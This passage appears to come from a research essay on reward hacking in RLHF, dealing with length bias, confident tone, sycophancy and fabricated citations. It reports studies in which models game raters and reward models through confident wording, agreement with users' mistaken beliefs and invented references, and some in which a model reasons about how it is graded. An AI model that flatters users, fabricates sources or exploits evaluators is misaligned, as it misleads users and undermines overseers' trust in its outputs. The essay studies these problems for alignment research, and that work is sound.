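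A fix can also replace one exploit with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model while deducting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model express more confidence and get fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its multiple-choice score stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

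Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. There may be a simpler explanation: words like "probably" add tokens, so penalizing each token also encourages the model to omit expressions of doubt and some of its reasoning. Either way, controlling length, a textbook surface feature, increased expressed confidence, a cue that misleads people. The experiment used only one 3-billion-parameter model and one reward model, and it didn't measure what readers believed.

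Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts or overcorrects the bias, because the trained model goes on to write answers unlike those in the set. They recommend optimising against the repaired reward and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting answers. They reviewed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias. Surface exploits therefore seem easy to repair in large part because the tests could not have detected a shifted or overcorrected bias.

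### Repairs without better raters

The word "only" in the premise about belief exploits is too strong. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an expression of doubt, and they removed much of this bias without consulting any raters. They compared a reward model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) for each answer with and without "I'm not entirely sure", and averaged the differences to get a direction in the space of activations. They then subtracted the part of each activation that lay along this direction before the model computed its score.

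After the correction, the reward models still preferred direct wording where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and switched to hedged wording only where they had ranked them wrongly. Confident tone misleads people about correctness, but the same kind of correction that reduced reward models' bias towards length also reduced their bias towards confident tone.

Someone still had to decide that penalizing expressions of doubt was a mistake, and raters who trust a confident tone could not have told the researchers that. But the same is true of lists. Fabricated references are another partial exception, since a program can check whether a source exists, though this leaves many cases unresolved.

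Better information helps raters if it isn't one-sided. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Explanations in favor of the AI system's answer produced a very high rate of false trust, while explanations that covered both strengths and weaknesses produced the lowest. A developer who just gives raters more text to read could therefore increase false trust.

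### Three other ways to sort exploits

One alternative is to divide a cue's effect on the score into the parts that come from raters' taste, raters' beliefs and the reward model. This handles mixed cases, because one heading can have all three effects. It also suggests where to intervene. If the reward model adds the effect, the remedy is a model that copies people more faithfully, and if the effect comes through belief, it is information about correctness. If raters simply like headings, the developer has to decide whether that preference should count. But researchers cannot separate these effects using votes alone. It is also unclear how AI judges would fit, since researchers would first have to define what such a judge believes.

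A second option is to grade each cue by the share of its effect that runs through belief. In the notation used earlier, that is

$$\text{share} = \frac{w\,\Delta b}{d + w\,\Delta b + m}$$

In the earlier example, where 60% of uninformed raters and 54% of informed raters chose the formatted answer, the share would be about 60%. A graded measure like this can describe a cue that works mostly, but not entirely, through raters' beliefs.

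The two-way division fails when the two paths have opposite effects. Crowdworkers chose heavy jargon 20.9% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of −1.33. Suppose the jargon added 0.3 by making answers seem more reliable but subtracted 1.63 by making them unpleasant to read. The share through belief would be −23%, which is meaningless as a grade. If a cue's effects cancel completely, the share is undefined because its denominator is zero.

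The third option is to sort biases by remedy. Fein and colleagues separate biases that a simple linear correction can reduce from biases that resist it. They put length, expressions of doubt and answer position in the first group, and sycophancy and sensitivity to particular models' writing styles in the second. This helps a developer decide what to fix first, but it does not follow the division between text and belief, because it groups doubt with length.

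However, a class based on remedies depends on the available tools as much as on the exploit. Next year, retraining may fix a bias that a linear correction can't. The scheme also can't be used to predict whether an untested exploit will be easy to fix, because an exploit can be classified only after somebody has tried to fix it. It would be circular to argue that sycophancy is hard to fix because it belongs with the biases that are hard to fix.

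Applied to the four cues, the three schemes give an incomplete picture:

| Cue | Path, as far as known | Share through belief | Repair tried on reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | Taste or belief, not separated | Not measured | Separate score for formatting |
| Confident tone | Belief, at least in part | Not measured | Linear correction |
| Heavy jargon | Reward model, at least in part | May be negative | Counterexamples |
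| Irrelevant citations | Probably belief | Not measured | None among the studies described here |

Sorting by path explains the most. Grading by share would be more precise, but the third column has no numbers because nobody has run the experiment needed to get them.

### Telling raters whether the answer is correct

The comparison of informed and uninformed raters outlined for markdown would work for any cue that researchers can vary on its own, such as a reference. If raters who know whether the answer is correct show a weaker preference for the cue than raters who don't, the difference is evidence of the belief path.

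The experiment would need roughly 1,060 independent votes in each group for each cue to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing 60% from 54%.

In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) analysed designs in which some participants receive information about an intermediate step and others do not. These designs measure a treatment's total effect and its effect when the intermediate step is fixed. The difference between the two, the eliminated effect, combines the indirect effect with interactions, so the designs cannot isolate the indirect effect without further assumptions.

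The effect of headings could easily interact with whether raters know the answer is correct or wrong. Suppose 54% of raters prefer the version with headings when they know the answer is correct, but 62% do when they know it is wrong, because they have nothing else to choose by. If 60% of uninformed raters prefer it, the share of the effect that works through belief is about 60% using the correct answer and −21% using the wrong one. The researchers would have to report both. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) makes the general point that holding an intermediate variable fixed reveals a direct effect but does not by itself give the indirect one.

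Using the eliminated effect also requires what *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) calls a manipulation exclusion restriction. Here, telling raters that an answer is correct would have to affect their votes in the same way as their coming to believe it unaided. That might not hold, since raters who have been told may stop reading carefully and judge by appearance.

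The same paper gives reason to expect noisy results. It compares a new survey experiment on political candidates with two earlier ones. The estimated effects of candidates' characteristics in the new study correlated above 0.90 with those in each earlier one, both with and without the extra information. For the eliminated effects, the correlations among the three studies were only 0.45 to 0.59. Subtracting one uncertain estimate from another leaves more uncertainty than either had, so a grade based on the difference could change from one group of raters to the next.

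### Ratings before and after the truth

The closest existing study is the experiment in *When Should I Trust This?*, which involved 5,151 American adults who regularly used AI chatbots. Each saw one screenshot of an exchange about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either correct or incorrect, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, icons with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing extra. Everyone rated the chatbot before learning whether the answer was correct, then rated it again.

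Before learning whether an answer was correct, people rated its accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 if they saw a sign of high confidence and 3.62 if they saw a sign of low confidence. Ratings of correct and incorrect answers differed by the same amount, so the sign of confidence affected beliefs about accuracy as much as actual accuracy did.

The type of indicator also slightly affected trust at first. Trust was 0.13 standard deviations higher with confidence labels than with percentages, and 0.16 higher with source icons than with percentages. After the reveal, the differences between indicators were no longer statistically significant, while the gap in trust between correct and incorrect answers grew from 0.08 standard deviations to 1.94. The indicators' effect on people's overall impression of the chatbot also lost significance, although it should have persisted if people simply liked source icons.

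We would expect this if the indicators worked mainly through belief, but the evidence is weak. An effect can lose significance without vanishing, and this one was tiny even before the reveal. The reported test statistics imply that the type of indicator accounted for about 0.33% of the otherwise unexplained variation in trust before the reveal and 0.17% after it, while chance alone would give about 0.1%.

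The design also differs from the one needed. The same people rated the chatbot twice, and the second rating may have been partly a reaction to the first. People lost more trust in the chatbot when its wrong answers had been confident, so learning the truth both removed a false belief and gave them a reason to resent the indicator. They were asked how much they trusted the chatbot's responses in general, and never chose between two answers. The study supports the idea that indicators lose influence once people know the truth, but it can't be used to estimate a share for any cue in preference data.

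### Agreement with an existing belief

Sycophancy differs from the other cues because it works by agreeing with a mistaken belief that the rater already holds. A citation or a confident tone can instead create the mistaken belief that an answer is correct.

Suppose a rater is mistakenly 80% sure that copper corrodes first. An answer that agrees seems 80% likely to be right, and one that corrects the rater seems 20% likely. If raters value correctness as much as in the earlier pipe example, where w was 3.1, this difference of 0.6 gives the wrong answer an advantage of 1.86 and 87% of the votes, even without headings, references or jargon. Under the earlier assumptions about checking, the rater also has no reason to look anything up, because 80% is above the 70% threshold.

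The best-known evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with the user comes from Sharma and colleagues. Their statistical model used 23 features to predict which answer raters would choose, and it was right for 71.3% of held-out choices, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single feature, including agreement, changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and agreement did not always have the largest effect.

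*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines the same question in three preference data sets and accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between data sets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Some of the reward for agreement is therefore a reward for being right rather than an exploit, but we can't tell how much from Sharma and colleagues' average.

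A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues tested false agreement directly. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user stated a misconception, and compared persuasive answers that agreed with it to answers that corrected it. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The bare corrections gave no details, so some of that 95% may reflect a preference for fuller answers rather than agreement.

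Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing answer could not flatter them personally. It may have persuaded them, in which case it worked like an unfounded citation. Or they may have already held the same misconception, as many people do. The votes don't show which explanation is right, but asking the crowdworkers what they believed before they read the answers would have helped distinguish them.

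### Whether progress on length predicts progress on sycophancy

Optimists can point out that sycophancy responds to instructions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that told it to put accuracy before agreement. They compared it with the same model without such a prompt and with two deliberately sycophantic versions:

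| Measure | Accuracy prompt | No prompt | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the user's framing | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Correct after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| General knowledge | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |

A prompt more than halved uncritical acceptance of users' assumptions and hardly affected general knowledge. The preference model in Sharma and colleagues' study also favoured sycophancy less when its input began with a request for truthful answers. If the tendency can change this much without retraining, it doesn't look deeply entrenched.

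However, models are still sycophantic by default after years of attention to the problem. Without a prompt, GPT-5.4-mini gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 71.7% to 79.9% of the time on three sets of questions, where 50% would be neutral. Those questions are about opinions, so agreement was not necessarily an error. In reward models, too, sycophancy has been harder to correct than length bias or jargon. Fein and colleagues reduced length bias with a linear correction but classify sycophancy as resistant, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterexamples brought reward models closer to people on jargon but not on sycophancy.

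Naveed and Fain had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, those who talked to the accuracy version rated it below the default by 0.78 for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Training on such ratings would tend to undo what the prompt achieved. This effect seems to have a limit, since the two sycophantic versions earned no more approval than the default.

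People may have disliked the accuracy version because of its cold manner or because it disagreed with them. If the manner was the cause, developers could soften the wording and keep the disagreement, much as they could remove surplus bold type. If the disagreement itself was the cause, rewording would not be enough. The prompts changed both manner and disagreement, as Naveed and Fain acknowledge, so the results don't show which one people disliked. The policy questions also had no correct answers, so the participants were not knowingly choosing falsehood over truth.

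Progress on length and formatting suggests that developers can probably reduce stock phrases of praise, because they can count and remove them without knowing whether the user is right. Reducing agreement with false claims requires knowing which claims are true, because the same words of agreement can be correct in one conversation and sycophantic in another. Even length was harder to correct for than it looked, since some reward models now mark down long correct answers.

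### Selection without intent

An exploit can depend on a rater's false belief even if the model neither represents that belief nor intends to cause it. Suppose a language model adds a needless reference to 10% of its answers because people often do so in its training text, and raters' misplaced trust raises those answers' scores by 0.62. By the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, training at β = 3 multiplies the odds of adding a reference by about 6.4, so the model adds one to 42% of its answers. The calculation uses only the original probability and the added score, not anything the model knows about its readers.

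Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation works the same way. It compares the rater's estimate with the true value, and the agent that hides its error messages could be a simple table of options and their probabilities.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, describes a real case where the behaviour is clear but the cause is not. Twelve open models from successive stages of training were given 900 questions on law, science and medicine. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in models that had been through later training but not in the original base models, and the two groups' changes differed by 47.8 percentage points. An evaluator trained only on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed, preferred the later models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

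Selection by raters who do not open references would produce this result. But the models may instead have learnt to follow instructions, including instructions to supply sources they did not have. Naboulsi also predicted that later training would raise fabrication most where it was most tempting, but this did not happen. The study did not change the reward during training, so it cannot show that the reward caused the fabrication. Naboulsi does not claim that the models deceive strategically.

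Some models may nevertheless represent their evaluators. Wang and colleagues argue that training on shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as something separate from the task. Naboulsi cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which a model trained on 80 exploitable tasks reasoned about how it was being graded. Unlike votes or false positive rates, this evidence comes from the model's reasoning. For citations, researchers could tell a model that the reader will open every link, then check whether the model invents fewer sources. A drop would suggest that the model takes the reader into account, although it could also have learnt that such requests usually come with real sources.
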